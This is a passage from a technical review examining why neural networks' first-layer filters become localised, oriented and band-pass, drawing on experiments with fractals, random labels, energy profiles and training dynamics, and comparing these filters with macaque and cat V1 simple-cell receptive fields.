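Freezing the first layer lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.8 points. Yosinski and colleagues found almost no loss when they copied first layers between networks trained on two halves of ImageNet. The difference suggests that filters learned from fractals suit photographs less well than filters learned from other photographs, but the comparison is rough because the networks and procedures differed.

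Nakashima, Kataoka and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?*, repeated the experiment with a vision transformer trained on fractal images. Its patch-embedding filters also differed from those of a transformer trained on ImageNet, though in one place they call the difference slight. After further training on CIFAR-10, the fractal-trained network reached 97.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 for one first trained on ImageNet with labels, 94.5 for one first trained on smooth random noise, and 78.3 for one with no earlier training. Networks can therefore perform almost equally well on photographs even when their first-layer filters look different.

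### Training on a single image

A single image may be enough to train the first layer. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, expanded one image into about 1.28 million by cropping, enlarging, rotating, flipping and recolouring it, and trained AlexNet on these without labels. They froze the network's weights and trained a linear classifier on each layer's outputs to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for one of the training methods, BiGAN, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

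| Training images | Accuracy from first layer (per cent) | Accuracy from fifth layer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 14.1 |
| One photograph | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| One drawing | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 images | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| All of ImageNet | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| All of ImageNet, with labels | 19.3 | 50.5 |

When trained on one image, the first layer did as well as when trained on all of ImageNet with its labels, but the fifth layer did far worse. Asano and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain only limited information about the statistics of natural images. The drawing worked as well as the photograph, so training the first layer does not require anything found only in photographs.

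This result is less of a problem for the image-statistics view than it seems, because filters depend on small patches, and a photograph of 2,560 by 1,920 pixels contains millions of overlapping ones. Bell and Sejnowski needed only four photographs, and Olshausen and Field ten. The alterations also change the statistics of the training data. In tests on CIFAR-10, a first layer trained on one unaltered image scored 57.9 per cent, about the same as random weights (57.8). Rotating the image raised the score to 61.4 and changing its scale raised it to 67.9, close to the 68.1 from all the alterations together. Photographs have roughly the same statistics at every scale, and enlarging random crops may give a single picture more of this property.

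As with Baradad and colleagues' noise, these scores measure how useful the layer's outputs are. They do not establish that the filters are Gabor-like.

### Changed colours, brain scans and satellite pictures

Preprocessing the images differently can be enough to change the filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet by repeatedly grouping images according to the network's own outputs and teaching it to predict the groups. The paper reports that on raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour. When the researchers first applied a Sobel filter, which replaces brightness with its rate of change across small neighbourhoods, the learned filters acted like edge detectors. The network and the learning method were the same, so neither is sufficient to produce edge detectors. But the Sobel filter itself detects edges, so the second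 result partly reflects the preprocessing.

Evidence from medical images is thinner. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) studied three networks trained on brain images, one to classify the person's sex and two to detect artificial lesions. The researchers searched for the input image that most activated each first-layer filter. In all three networks they found wavy lines like zebra stripes, which they compare with the patterns that activate V1.

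Stripes are weaker evidence of a Gabor-like filter than they seem. An image that strongly excites a filter at many positions tends to fill with the frequency the filter responds to most, and even a filter with random weights has such a frequency. A striped image can therefore come from a filter that is neither localised nor clearly oriented. Displaying the weights would show whether the filter is Gabor-like.

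There is better evidence that medical and satellite images share some statistics with photographs. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2026) applied Gabor wavelets and AlexNet's first-layer filters to satellite pictures, everyday photographs and synthetic brain scans. A scale mixture of normals, which pools Gaussians of different variances, fitted the filter outputs much better than a single Gaussian did. Such a mixture has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the sparse responses that sparse coding and ICA exploit seem to extend beyond natural scenes. But the study didn't train a network on these images. An elliptical distribution can also produce scale-mixture outputs for every filter, so the result doesn't show that a learner would choose Gabor-like filters.

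### Sounds

One of the cleaner tests uses sound instead of images. In *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, Lewicki (2002) applied the same approach as ICA for images to look for the filters that encode short stretches of sound most efficiently. A sound varies only in time, so its filters can be localised and band-pass but can't have an orientation.

The same method gave different filters for different sounds. Animal calls gave filters like long waves, similar to those of a Fourier analysis. Environmental sounds that did not come from animals gave wavelets, which are shorter at higher frequencies. Only a combination of the two gave filters whose bandwidths grew with frequency roughly as they do in auditory nerve fibres. The goal of efficient coding therefore does not by itself determine whether the filters are local.

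### Which statistics each property needs

The evidence is strongest for locality. A learner that can place weights anywhere in the image needs higher-order statistics to concentrate them in one region. Lufkin and colleagues' networks need light-tailed pixels, whereas ICA works with any departure from a Gaussian. A convolutional network needs these statistics less because each filter already covers only a small part of the image.

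Whether a filter is band-pass seems to depend more on how brightness and coarse patterns are treated than on what the images show. When Lufkin and colleagues passed their data through spot filters like those of the retina before training, the learned filters developed neighbouring regions of opposite sign, which a simple bump lacks. This filtering changes the images' second-order statistics by weakening the slow variations that dominate photographs. Brains and engineers both do something similar before learning starts, so an experimenter who changes only the content of the images may miss the cause.

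Orientation is the least certain of the three. Linsker's simulation produced oriented cells from noise, so they don't require oriented structure in the images. The upright squares suggest that such structure still affects which angles a network prefers. A direct test would train the same convolutional architecture separately on two sets of images with identical correlations, only one of which contains edges, and measure the orientation and bandwidth of every first-layer filter. Even that might not isolate the images as the cause, because the training task may also matter. Ingrosso and Goldt's sharpened images contain boundaries at every angle, but a network can tell long correlations from short ones without detecting a boundary's angle.

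## What happens when the task or the training changes

Gabor-like filters might recur because they detect edges, which mark the outlines of objects and so help a network recognize them. If so, networks should not learn the filters when the labels carry no information, and networks without the filters should classify images less accurately. The evidence for both predictions is weak, although most of the tests measured which frequencies the first layer responds to, not the shapes of its filters.

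### One profile for a whole layer

Individual filters are awkward to compare across networks, because two layers can cover the same patterns with different units. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Rhea Chowers and Yair Weiss therefore describe a first layer by a single list of numbers, its energy profile. They take the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the image patches and compute, for each component,

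eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where w₁, …, w_K are the layer's K filters, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The number eᵢ is the typical size of a filter's response to component i. The components of photograph patches are approximately waves, so the profile shows how sensitive the whole layer is to each spatial frequency.

In the ring of four pixels from the discussion of PCA, for example, the components are the flat pattern, two copies of the slow wave and the fastest wave, each scaled to length 1. The edge filter (1, −1, 0, 0) has squared responses of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to them, so it does not respond to uniform brightness and responds most to the fastest wave.

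Chowers and Weiss compare two layers by correlating their profiles. They trained ResNet18 and VGG11, a shallower version of VGG16, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
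| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Untrained filters respond about equally to all frequencies because their weights are random. Training made the layers much more sensitive to middle frequencies than to very low or very high ones.

### Random labels and frozen filters

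The random-label test assigns each training image a random category. A large network can still memorise these categories, but no feature of the images predicts them. The profiles were nevertheless almost the same as with true labels, so the preference for middle frequencies doesn't depend on meaningful labels.

Chowers and Weiss also trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer fixed at its random starting weights. The shallower networks lost some performance, but the deeper ones had almost the same loss and accuracy as fully trained networks, apparently because the later layers learned to compensate. Many different first layers therefore work equally well for the task, yet training still produces the same profile.

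Yosinski and colleagues found the opposite with AlexNet on ImageNet, where accuracy fell when they froze random first-layer filters. The size of the layer probably explains much of the difference. Random filters in VGG's first layer almost certainly keep all the information in each 3 by 3 window, but AlexNet's first layer has too few filters for that, so random ones discard much that later layers could have used. The choice of filters matters more when the layer is a bottleneck, so the frozen-layer result from VGG shouldn't be extended to AlexNet, the network with the clearest Gabor-like filters.

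A network can also learn a feature that it doesn't need. Training changes the weights to reduce the current error, and a first layer that suits the images may reduce that error sooner, even if later layers could have reached the same accuracy without such a first layer.

### Why training favours middle frequencies

To explain the consistent profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer, keeps negative outputs, and averages the outputs of all its filters over all positions to produce one number. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the label. Leaving out constant factors, the weight w that the average filter gives to one component changes at each step by

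Δw = η(b − λ²w)

Here η is the learning rate, λ² is the variance of the patches along that component, and b is the covariance between the component and the label. A filter that starts at zero has, after t steps, the weight

w = b · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ²

Chowers and Weiss assume that the label is uncorrelated with any single component, and they found correlations close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet categories. With unlimited data, b would then be zero and the filter would learn nothing. But a finite training set always contains small accidental correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λ. Substituting λ for b gives the profile

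eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

which contains the variances of the images, the learning rate and the number of steps, and no labels. The table works it out for η = 0.1 and three components. If power falls with the square of frequency, as in Field's photographs, the second and third components have about 3 and 32 times the frequency of the first.

| Training steps | λ² = 1 | λ² = 0.1 | λ² = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
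| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 31.6 |

After 100 steps the layer responds most strongly to the middle component. Its response to the strongest component reached its limit of 1/λ early, while its response to the weakest has barely begun to grow. The peak lies where λ² is about 1.26/(ηt), so training ten times as long roughly triples the peak frequency. With unlimited training the response to every component reaches 1/λ, which is whitening. A preference for middle frequencies therefore indicates that training stopped before the layer had fully learned the finest patterns.

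The simple network's formula also fits real networks. Using the best-fitting value of t, Chowers and Weiss obtained average correlations with the learned profiles of 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.1 for untrained filters. The first layers also removed much of the redundancy between positions, as partial whitening should. The colour values of pixels ten apart had a correlation above 0.5. Learned filters reduced it to around 0.2, while random filters left it almost unchanged.

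Chowers and Weiss ran two further experiments, one changing the images and the other the labels. When they strengthened one component in every patch, the profile changed as the formula predicted. This counts against Hadji and Wildes's claim that networks learn the same filters whatever the images contain, at least for frequencies. In the other experiment, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by the strength of their fifteenth component and used the ranking as the label. The correlation between the resulting profile and the one for random labels dropped to about zero. So a task can reshape the first layer if its labels depend directly on the strength of a frequency, but object labels mostly don't.

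### What the profile leaves out

The energy profile does not change under any rotation of the filter set, meaning any mixing of the filters that preserves lengths and angles. For example, replacing two filters w₁ and w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves the sum of their squared responses to every pattern unchanged.

On the ring of four pixels, the edge filters (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) each cover only two neighbouring pixels. Mixing them gives (1, −1, 1, −1)/√2, which is the fastest wave, and (1, −1, −1, 1)/√2. Both of these cover the whole ring. The squared profile is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for either pair, so it can't distinguish localised filters from extended ones.

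Mixing filters can remove orientation selectivity in the same way. The 7 by 7 Gabor filter from the first worked example responds with a strength of about 10.2 to vertical stripes of wavelength 4 and about 0.05 to horizontal ones. Mixing it with a copy rotated by 90 degrees produces two filters that each respond to both sets of stripes with a strength of about 7.2 or 7.3, so neither is selective for vertical over horizontal. The pair still has the same profile as before.

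Whitening is the most extreme case, because PCA waves, spots and ICA edges, suitably scaled, all whiten photographs and so have the same profile, 1/λ. Two layers can therefore have the same profile without both having Gabor-shaped filters. This also makes Leutenegger's nearly random-looking filters less puzzling, because a layer as a whole can respond most to middle frequencies while each of its filters looks like noise.

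Because the simple network behind the formula only averages its filters, every filter receives the same change at every step. Filters that start near zero therefore become near copies of one another, whereas AlexNet learns many different ones. The accidental correlations that drive the learning also have random signs, so the shared filter is a sum of waves that do not align to form an edge.

### Filters drawn from a learned covariance

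Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had already found that the covariance of the first layer's weights reflects the covariance of the image patches. They proved it for Gaussian inputs by a symmetry argument. If patches vary equally in two directions, rotating one direction into the other doesn't change the training, so on average the learned weights must also vary equally in both. The weights and the patches therefore share their principal components. The proof holds for any architecture or learning rate, and leaves open only how strongly the weights use each component.

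In experiments on CIFAR-10, this strength first rose with the variance of the component and then fell, for both random and true labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest informally that the network learns components with more variance faster, but that training reduces the weights of the very strongest, which would otherwise overwhelm the rest of the signal.

They also tested how much the covariance helps a network learn. Training VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels made it learn faster afterwards on 25,000 other images, even after they scaled the weights back to their original size. In a small network with 3 by 3 filters, they then replaced the learned filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave almost all of the speedup. They had the right frequencies but did not preserve any shape that training had given to an individual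 filter.

The team also calculated starting weights directly from the images, without training on random labels. In a network with three convolutional layers, test accuracy after 100 steps was 31 per cent with an ordinary start, 33 with calculated weights in the first layer, and 40 with calculated weights in all three. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 53, 55 and 56 per cent. The right frequencies therefore help, mainly by speeding up early training. They don't guarantee a better result, since the VGG16 network ended up with lower test accuracy on real labels than one trained from scratch.

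A 3 by 3 window hardly has room for a Gabor shape, so these experiments can't show that the shape is useless in a larger one. Maennel and colleagues found that the alignment was not obvious in individual filters from networks with a 5 by 5 first layer. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, had earlier shown first-layer filters from CIFAR-10 networks trained with true and with random labels. They took the filters as support for the idea that a network memorising random labels still uses patterns that images share, but didn't measure the filters' shape.

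*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that both studies left out data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring of images used in almost all vision training. Maennel and colleagues omitted it deliberately. Altered copies of an image share a label, so even when labels are random, augmentation trains the network to treat the copies alike, which is a weak form of supervision.

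### When the Gabor shapes form

Ricci and colleagues tracked the first-layer filters of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 during training on ImageNet. Using weights saved at 50 points, they applied each filter to random patches and calculated the excess kurtosis of the outputs. It was close to zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor shapes appeared during this rise, within roughly the first pass through ImageNet (10,000 steps of 128 images), and sharpened over the rest of training.

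The timing suggests that training finds the directions in which photographs are least Gaussian, but kurtosis doesn't depend only on a filter's shape. Contrast varies from patch to patch, so almost any filter that ignores uniform brightness has heavy-tailed outputs. Learning to ignore uniform brightness changes the energy profile, and second-order statistics can produce that change. Bell and Sejnowski's measurements help separate the two effects. Their ICA and PCA filters both whiten the images and so have nearly the same profile, but the PCA outputs had only a little over a third of the excess kurtosis of the ICA outputs. On their patches, then, about a third of the ICA filters' excess kurtosis required no edge shape, and the rest depended on how the filters divided up the frequencies.

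The study also found that stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, needs about d³ samples to find a single non-Gaussian direction in d-dimensional artificial data. That is fewer than FastICA needs but more than the best efficient methods need. Smoothing the objective reduces the number to about d², but only if researchers match the objective to the data.

For a colour filter of 11 by 11 pixels, d is 363 and d³ is about 48 million. AlexNet's first layer takes about 3,000 patches from each image, so about 16,000 images, little more than 1 per cent of ImageNet, contain 48 million patches. This estimate ignores constant factors and the overlap between patches, and naming objects is a different objective from ICA. Even so, a shortage of data seems unlikely to stop ordinary training from finding such directions in photographs.

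Photographs may also be easier to learn from than the artificial data. Ricci and colleagues compared the average fourth power of a filter's output with that of a random filter. The ratio was larger for Gabor filters on ImageNet patches than for artificial data with a heavy-tailed hidden cause, where it is 2. This fits their finding that FastICA needs fewer samples on photographs, though they warn that their estimates of the ratio converge slowly as patches grow.

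### Training without labels, and training against attacks

Self-supervised training gives a network a task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Asano and colleagues trained AlexNet this way on altered copies of a single image, and its first-layer filters closely resembled those from supervised training, with Gabor-like edge detectors and colour blobs. This gives some evidence about the filters' shape, which accuracy scores don't measure, although they compared the filters by eye. The choice of image also mattered, since two of the three training methods produced less crisp filters and worse results on one of the pictures.

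A first layer can learn oriented filters even when it is trained without any later layers. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, trained AlexNet's first layer by itself on small patches of ImageNet photographs. They trained it to give similar outputs for two slightly altered crops of the same patch while keeping its output features uncorrelated. They compared its 64 filters with those of an ordinary AlexNet and of one trained adversarially, on images altered to make it fail.

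The first layers of all three networks learned varied oriented filters at several scales. The ordinary network's filters tended towards high frequencies and narrow bandwidths, while the other two networks had more low-frequency filters. The adversarially trained network had fewer localised, non-oriented filters. The task therefore affected the mix of filters but not whether oriented ones appeared.

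Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested their filters by fixing the first two layers of AlexNet and training the rest to name objects. This network correctly classified 52.7 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 59.0 per cent for the standard supervised version, but it did better on distorted images, at 49.2 per cent compared with 44.3. Supervised training seems to adapt the early layers to ordinary ImageNet images, though the comparison covers the first two layers together and not the first alone.

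In a much shallower network, filters learned without labels came closer to matching supervised ones in accuracy. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) reports an error rate of 23.40 per cent when only the final classifier learned from labels and 22.57 per cent when the whole network did.

Adversarial training can change a first layer more drastically. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3 by 3 filters of 71 adversarially trained models with those of ordinary models of the same designs. The differences were largest in the deepest layers and in the first, where the robust models mostly learned filters that can partly remove the attacker's changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a robust network for reading handwritten digits had only three non-zero filters in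 its first layer. These acted as thresholds that suppress small changes in brightness, and an ordinary network trained on the same task had no such filters. A different objective can therefore remove most of the first layer's filters even when the images and architecture stay the same.

### Do correlations set the frequencies and higher-order statistics the shapes?

These findings suggest that the correlations between pixels determine which frequencies the first layer covers, and that higher-order statistics determine how the layer divides those frequencies among individual filters.

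Theory gives a good reason for such a division. A linear network trained to reduce squared error learns from the images only through their correlations and the covariances between pixels and labels, so it can't respond to the alignment of waves that makes an edge sharp. Replacing negative outputs with zero changes this, because the result then depends on which patterns share a filter, and mixing the filters is no longer harmless. The limited experimental evidence agrees with the division. Ingrosso and Goldt's networks learned localised filters from sharp-edged images but only waves from Gaussian images with the same correlations.

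The correlations in the training images fix the profile only for a given amount of ordinary training. Adversarial training gave AlexNet more low-frequency filters, even though the correlations in ImageNet are the same for every network that trains on it. Photographs have little contrast at high frequencies, so a small change to every pixel can easily outweigh the real signal there, and a network that has to resist such changes has reason to ignore those frequencies. Chowers and Weiss's formula includes the number of training steps but has no term for the effect of adversarial training.

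The second half has less support. Most of the measurements with random labels come from networks with 3 by 3 filters, whereas the kurtosis measurements come from networks trained on ImageNet with true labels. If an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with random labels showed the same early rise in kurtosis and the same Gabor shapes, the shapes would depend little on the task. Training such a network is feasible, because networks can fit random labels even on ImageNet without much more training time.

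Comparisons that use the same images but vary the task or the training, such as the one by Parthasarathy and colleagues, suggest that task and training also affect filter shape. *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) compared the first layers of ResNet18 networks trained on chest X-rays and on microscope images of tissue. Some networks learned from labels, and others learned to predict rotations, match altered copies of an image, or solve puzzles made from its shuffled pieces. The puzzles produced more Gabor-like filters than the other tasks. Higher-order image statistics alone can't explain this difference, because every network received the same images. However, the comparison covers only 16 randomly chosen filters per network, judged by eye, and some tasks may have trained the first layer more thoroughly than others. Networks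 that started from the more Gabor-like filters were not substantially better at later learning to classify the images from partly incorrect labels.

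## Are V1 cells and network filters the same thing?

Agreement between networks and the visual cortex would be much stronger evidence for a natural kind than agreement among networks, because the cortex developed independently of network design. But V1 neurons and network filters can both be localised, oriented and band-pass and still differ in their range of shapes, how they respond to a whole image, and how they formed.

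### Measuring a neuron's receptive field

Researchers can read a network filter's weights from a file, but they have to infer a V1 cell's filter from its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. Visual signals reach the cell through the retina and a relay in the thalamus, so the inferred filter includes the combined effect of these stages.

One common method is reverse correlation. The experimenter shows a rapid sequence of random images and averages the ones that came just before a spike. Suppose a cell responds to three pixels in a row, each randomly +1 or −1, and fires on average 4 − x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ spikes per image. It fires 8 spikes for a bright pixel between two dark ones and none for the reverse. Averaging the images, each counted once per spike, gives (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25). This has the same shape as the cell's weights, (−1, 2, −1), but is a quarter of the size.

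Hubel and Wiesel used simpler stimuli, such as spots of light and bars. In the cells they named simple, a map made with spots predicted the orientation, width and position of the bar that drew the strongest response. Ringach (2004) explains that they defined complex cells, the other main type, as those that were not simple. They proposed that a simple cell adds up the outputs of thalamic cells whose round receptive fields lie along a line, and that a complex cell adds up simple cells with the same preferred angle at slightly different positions. If this is right, a simple cell's oriented filter is built in several stages, which makes it more like the edge detectors that VGG16 can build from several 3 by 3 layers than like a filter in AlexNet's first layer.

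Later researchers replaced the early definition with a measurement. They move a striped pattern (a grating) across the receptive field and divide the amplitude of the rise and fall in firing rate by the average rate. A cell counts as simple if the ratio is above 1. A unit that applies a band-pass filter and sets negative outputs to zero, like those in AlexNet's first layer, would score π/2, or about 1.57. A cell that fires steadily as the stripes go by would score close to 0.

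### Gabor fits in cats and monkeys

Jones and Palmer (1987) supplied the standard evidence that simple cells are Gabor filters. They fitted a two-dimensional Gabor function to the measured profile of each cat simple cell they studied, and found that the residuals had no spatial structure and were indistinguishable from random error. They also compared two independent measurements of each cell, one made with small spots of light and the other with gratings. Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) described the grating measurements in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*. They recorded from 36 simple cells while showing gratings drawn in random order from a 16 by 16 array of frequencies and orientations.

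The comparison tests whether a cell behaves like a filter. If it does, its response to spots determines its response to every grating, and Gabor functions fitted separately to the two sets of data should have nearly the same parameters. Most of the parameters were highly correlated. This is better evidence than the quality of the fits, because a residual that looks like random error shows only that the data were too noisy to reveal a departure from the formula. A formula that differs from a Gabor function by 1 per cent would probably have passed the same test.

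Jones and Palmer concluded that an optimal strategy had evolved for sampling images in space and spatial frequency at once. Their fits don't establish this, because a cell's receptive field can be Gabor-like for reasons unrelated to Gabor's bound.

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, extended the measurements to macaques. He used reverse correlation with random gratings instead of random pixels. The average response to each grating gives the amount of that grating in the receptive field, and adding the gratings in those amounts rebuilds the profile. The animals were anaesthetised and paralysed, but small eye movements could still spoil the result. A typical cell in the part of the visual field he describes prefers about 4 cycles per degree, so a drift of a thirtieth of a degree moves the stripes by more than an eighth of a cycle. Ringach discarded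 37 of 107 measurements for reasons like this and kept 70 cells.

Gabor functions also summarised these cells well, but the fits leave out each cell's time course. Ringach analysed each cell's profile at the moment it was strongest, which was 74 milliseconds after the stimulus in one of his examples. He excluded a minority of cells, most of them selective for the direction of motion, because their stripes shifted steadily during the response. Filters in a network trained on still photographs have no equivalent of this shift.

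### Width and length in units of the wavelength

Even if V1 cells and network filters both fit the Gabor formula, their parameter values may differ. Olshausen and Field had compared only averages. In 1998 Hans van Hateren and Arjen van der Schaaf compared whole distributions for ICA filters and macaque cells. They reported that the two matched well in bandwidth, aspect ratio and length, but not in scale. The ICA filters clustered near the finest stripes that the pixel grid can represent, while the cells varied much more. Ringach points out that the comparisons up to then had relied on one-dimensional measurements.

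His own comparison uses two numbers for each cell:

n_x = σ_x · f and n_y = σ_y · f

Here σ_x and σ_y are the widths of the Gaussian bump across and along the stripes, and f is the frequency of the wave, so n_x and n_y are these widths measured in wavelengths. Moving, rotating or enlarging a filter, or shifting its phase, changes neither number, so they isolate its shape. The 7 by 7 filter worked out at the start, with σ = 2 and λ = 4, has n_x = n_y = 0.5.

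The table shows what n_x means for a filter with a bright central stripe. Its values come from the Gabor formula and ignore the cut-off at the edge of a grid.

| n_x | Depth of the dark flanks, relative to the centre | Response to uniform light, relative to the best stripes | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 per cent | 100 per cent | Not band-pass |
| 0.30 | 33 per cent | 34 per cent | 2.3 octaves |
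| 0.50 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent | 1.1 octaves |

Ringach's cells lay roughly along a single curve in the plane of n_x and n_y, with blob-like cells near the origin and cells with several long stripes far from it. The median distance from the origin was 0.43, compared with 0.71 for the worked filter, so more than half of the cells had fewer or shorter stripes, relative to their wavelength, than a textbook Gabor filter. Cells near the origin, which Ringach describes as common in monkey V1, respond to lines at almost any angle, and some prefer uniform light to stripes.

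Jones and Palmer's published data for the cat fell in much the same region, shifted slightly towards fewer stripes. Ringach thought the shift might result from their use of small spots, because weak responses at the edge of the receptive field can go undetected.

The learned codes did not match the cells. The ICA filters from van Hateren's group clustered near one point in the plane, so they differed little except in position, angle and size. The units from Olshausen's sparse coding model were more scattered. Both sets lay mostly to the right of the cells, meaning they had more stripes, and neither had many blob-like units.

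Ringach took care to compare the right objects, because in a sparse code, as in ICA, a unit's receptive field differs from its pattern. In a sparse code it also depends on competition from other units. He showed that the receptive fields are approximately the rows of

(ΦᵀΦ + μI)⁻¹Φᵀ

where the columns of Φ are the patterns, I is the identity matrix and μ is a small positive constant. Take two pixels and two patterns, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with μ = 0.1. The first unit's pattern uses only the first pixel, but its receptive field is (0.87, −0.56). The negative weight arises because light on the second pixel activates the other unit, which then suppresses this one. Over a full set of patterns, the formula's receptive fields had a correlation of 0.89 with those from a simulated mapping experiment. The example suggests that competition can add flanks that the patterns themselves lack, although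 Ringach does not offer this as the reason for the extra stripes.

The results on phase were mixed. Ringach treated mirror images and reversals of light and dark as the same shape, which leaves a scale from even symmetry (a bar) to odd symmetry (an edge). Jones and Palmer had found phases spread uniformly in the cat, as had the other studies of that species. In the macaque, Ringach found them clustered at both ends of the scale, and cells sharply tuned for angle and frequency tended to be odd. The sparse code also favoured odd shapes, so it agreed with the sharply tuned cells. Ringach suspected that earlier studies had missed the pattern because of eye movements or because they reduced each field to one dimension, but he did not rule out a real difference between cats and monkeys.

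He thought it premature to reject the theories. The predicted shapes depend on the training images, how the modeller prepares them and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. He also suggested that simple cells might not form a complete representation of the image, although both theories assume they do.

### Changing the sparsity assumption

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, put the mismatch down to the kind of sparsity in the models. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows smoothly with each unit's strength. Rehn and Sommer called this soft sparseness and replaced it with a hard version, in which each active unit costs a fixed amount θ however strong it is:

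E = ½ · (reconstruction error) + θ · (number of active units)

If units don't overlap, one that matches the patch with strength a reduces the first term by a²/2, so using it lowers the total only if a is greater than √(2θ). With θ = 0.31, the value they used, the threshold is 0.79. Two units that match with strengths 1.2 and 0.6 end up with activities of 1.2 and 0. A soft penalty of 0.31 times the strength would instead reduce them to 0.89 and 0.29, leaving both active.

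When units overlap, finding the best subset exactly is too slow, so Rehn and Sommer built a network that finds approximate solutions. They trained it on whitened 16 by 16 patches of natural images, with three times as many units as inputs, and compared it with a soft model of the same kind. The hard model produced blobs, edge detectors and filters with many stripes, and its distribution of n_x and n_y closely matched the monkey data. The soft model again produced mostly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer argue that the results differ because a hard code uses far fewer units for each patch, so each unit learns from a small, closely selected set of patches.

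They had reasons for hard sparseness apart from its fit to monkey data. When a simulated ideal observer had to identify image patches from spikes, the hard code needed almost ten times fewer spikes for the same success rate. Connections between neurons also store memories most efficiently when few cells are active at once.

The match is less impressive as a prediction than the title suggests. Rehn and Sommer tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose receptive fields were closest to the monkey data, so the agreement is partly a fit. They did the same for the soft model, so the comparison between the two models is fair, and spot checks suggested that small changes in θ made little difference. They also left out units whose Gabor fits were unstable because the field was centred outside the patch. The plots contain 447 units from the hard model and 302 from the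 soft one. A 16 by 16 patch has 256 pixels, so at three units per input each model should have had 768 units. If so, the comparison covers 58 per cent of the hard model's units and 39 per cent of the soft model's.

The hard penalty may not be necessary either, since codes with a soft |x| penalty and at least four times as many units as pixels can produce the same qualitative variety of shapes. The ratio in V1 is much higher. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that about 100,000 V1 neurons analyse the signals of 196 input fibres, a ratio of about 500 to 1 that no simulation of their kind could reach.

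These results make a match in the three defining properties weaker evidence. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, ICA and models of plastic neurons can all be written as one family of learning rules, in which a connection strengthens according to its input and a nonlinear function of the cell's output. On natural images, a broad class of these functions produces orientation-selective receptive fields. If so many rules lead to oriented filters, finding them in both a cortex and a model reveals little about whether the two learn in the same way. The distribution of filter shapes is more informative because it varies between models, and it is also where models and cortex agree least.

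The BCM rule, a theory of how connections between neurons change, can produce units that individually resemble V1 simple cells. But these units tend to settle on the same dominant features of the input, so as a population they describe images poorly, unlike V1 cells. Comparing a few good examples from each system would not reveal this difference.

Unlike either kind of model, trained classifiers have some first-layer units without a clear orientation, many of them colour blobs, and in this respect they are closer to the cortex. Double-opponent cells in V1 compare colours across space, but De and Horwitz (2021), in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, still described the visual features these cells represent as unclear. It is therefore too early to say that blobs in a network correspond to colour cells in a monkey, and Ringach's blob-like cells may have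 nothing to do with colour.

### Responses that one filter can't predict

A single Gabor filter models a simple cell, so even a perfect match in shape would cover only part of what V1 does. V1 also has complex cells, which respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact position. In recordings made with natural images, 17 of 26 complex cells responded to two main patterns, close to a pair of Gabor functions a quarter of a cycle apart.

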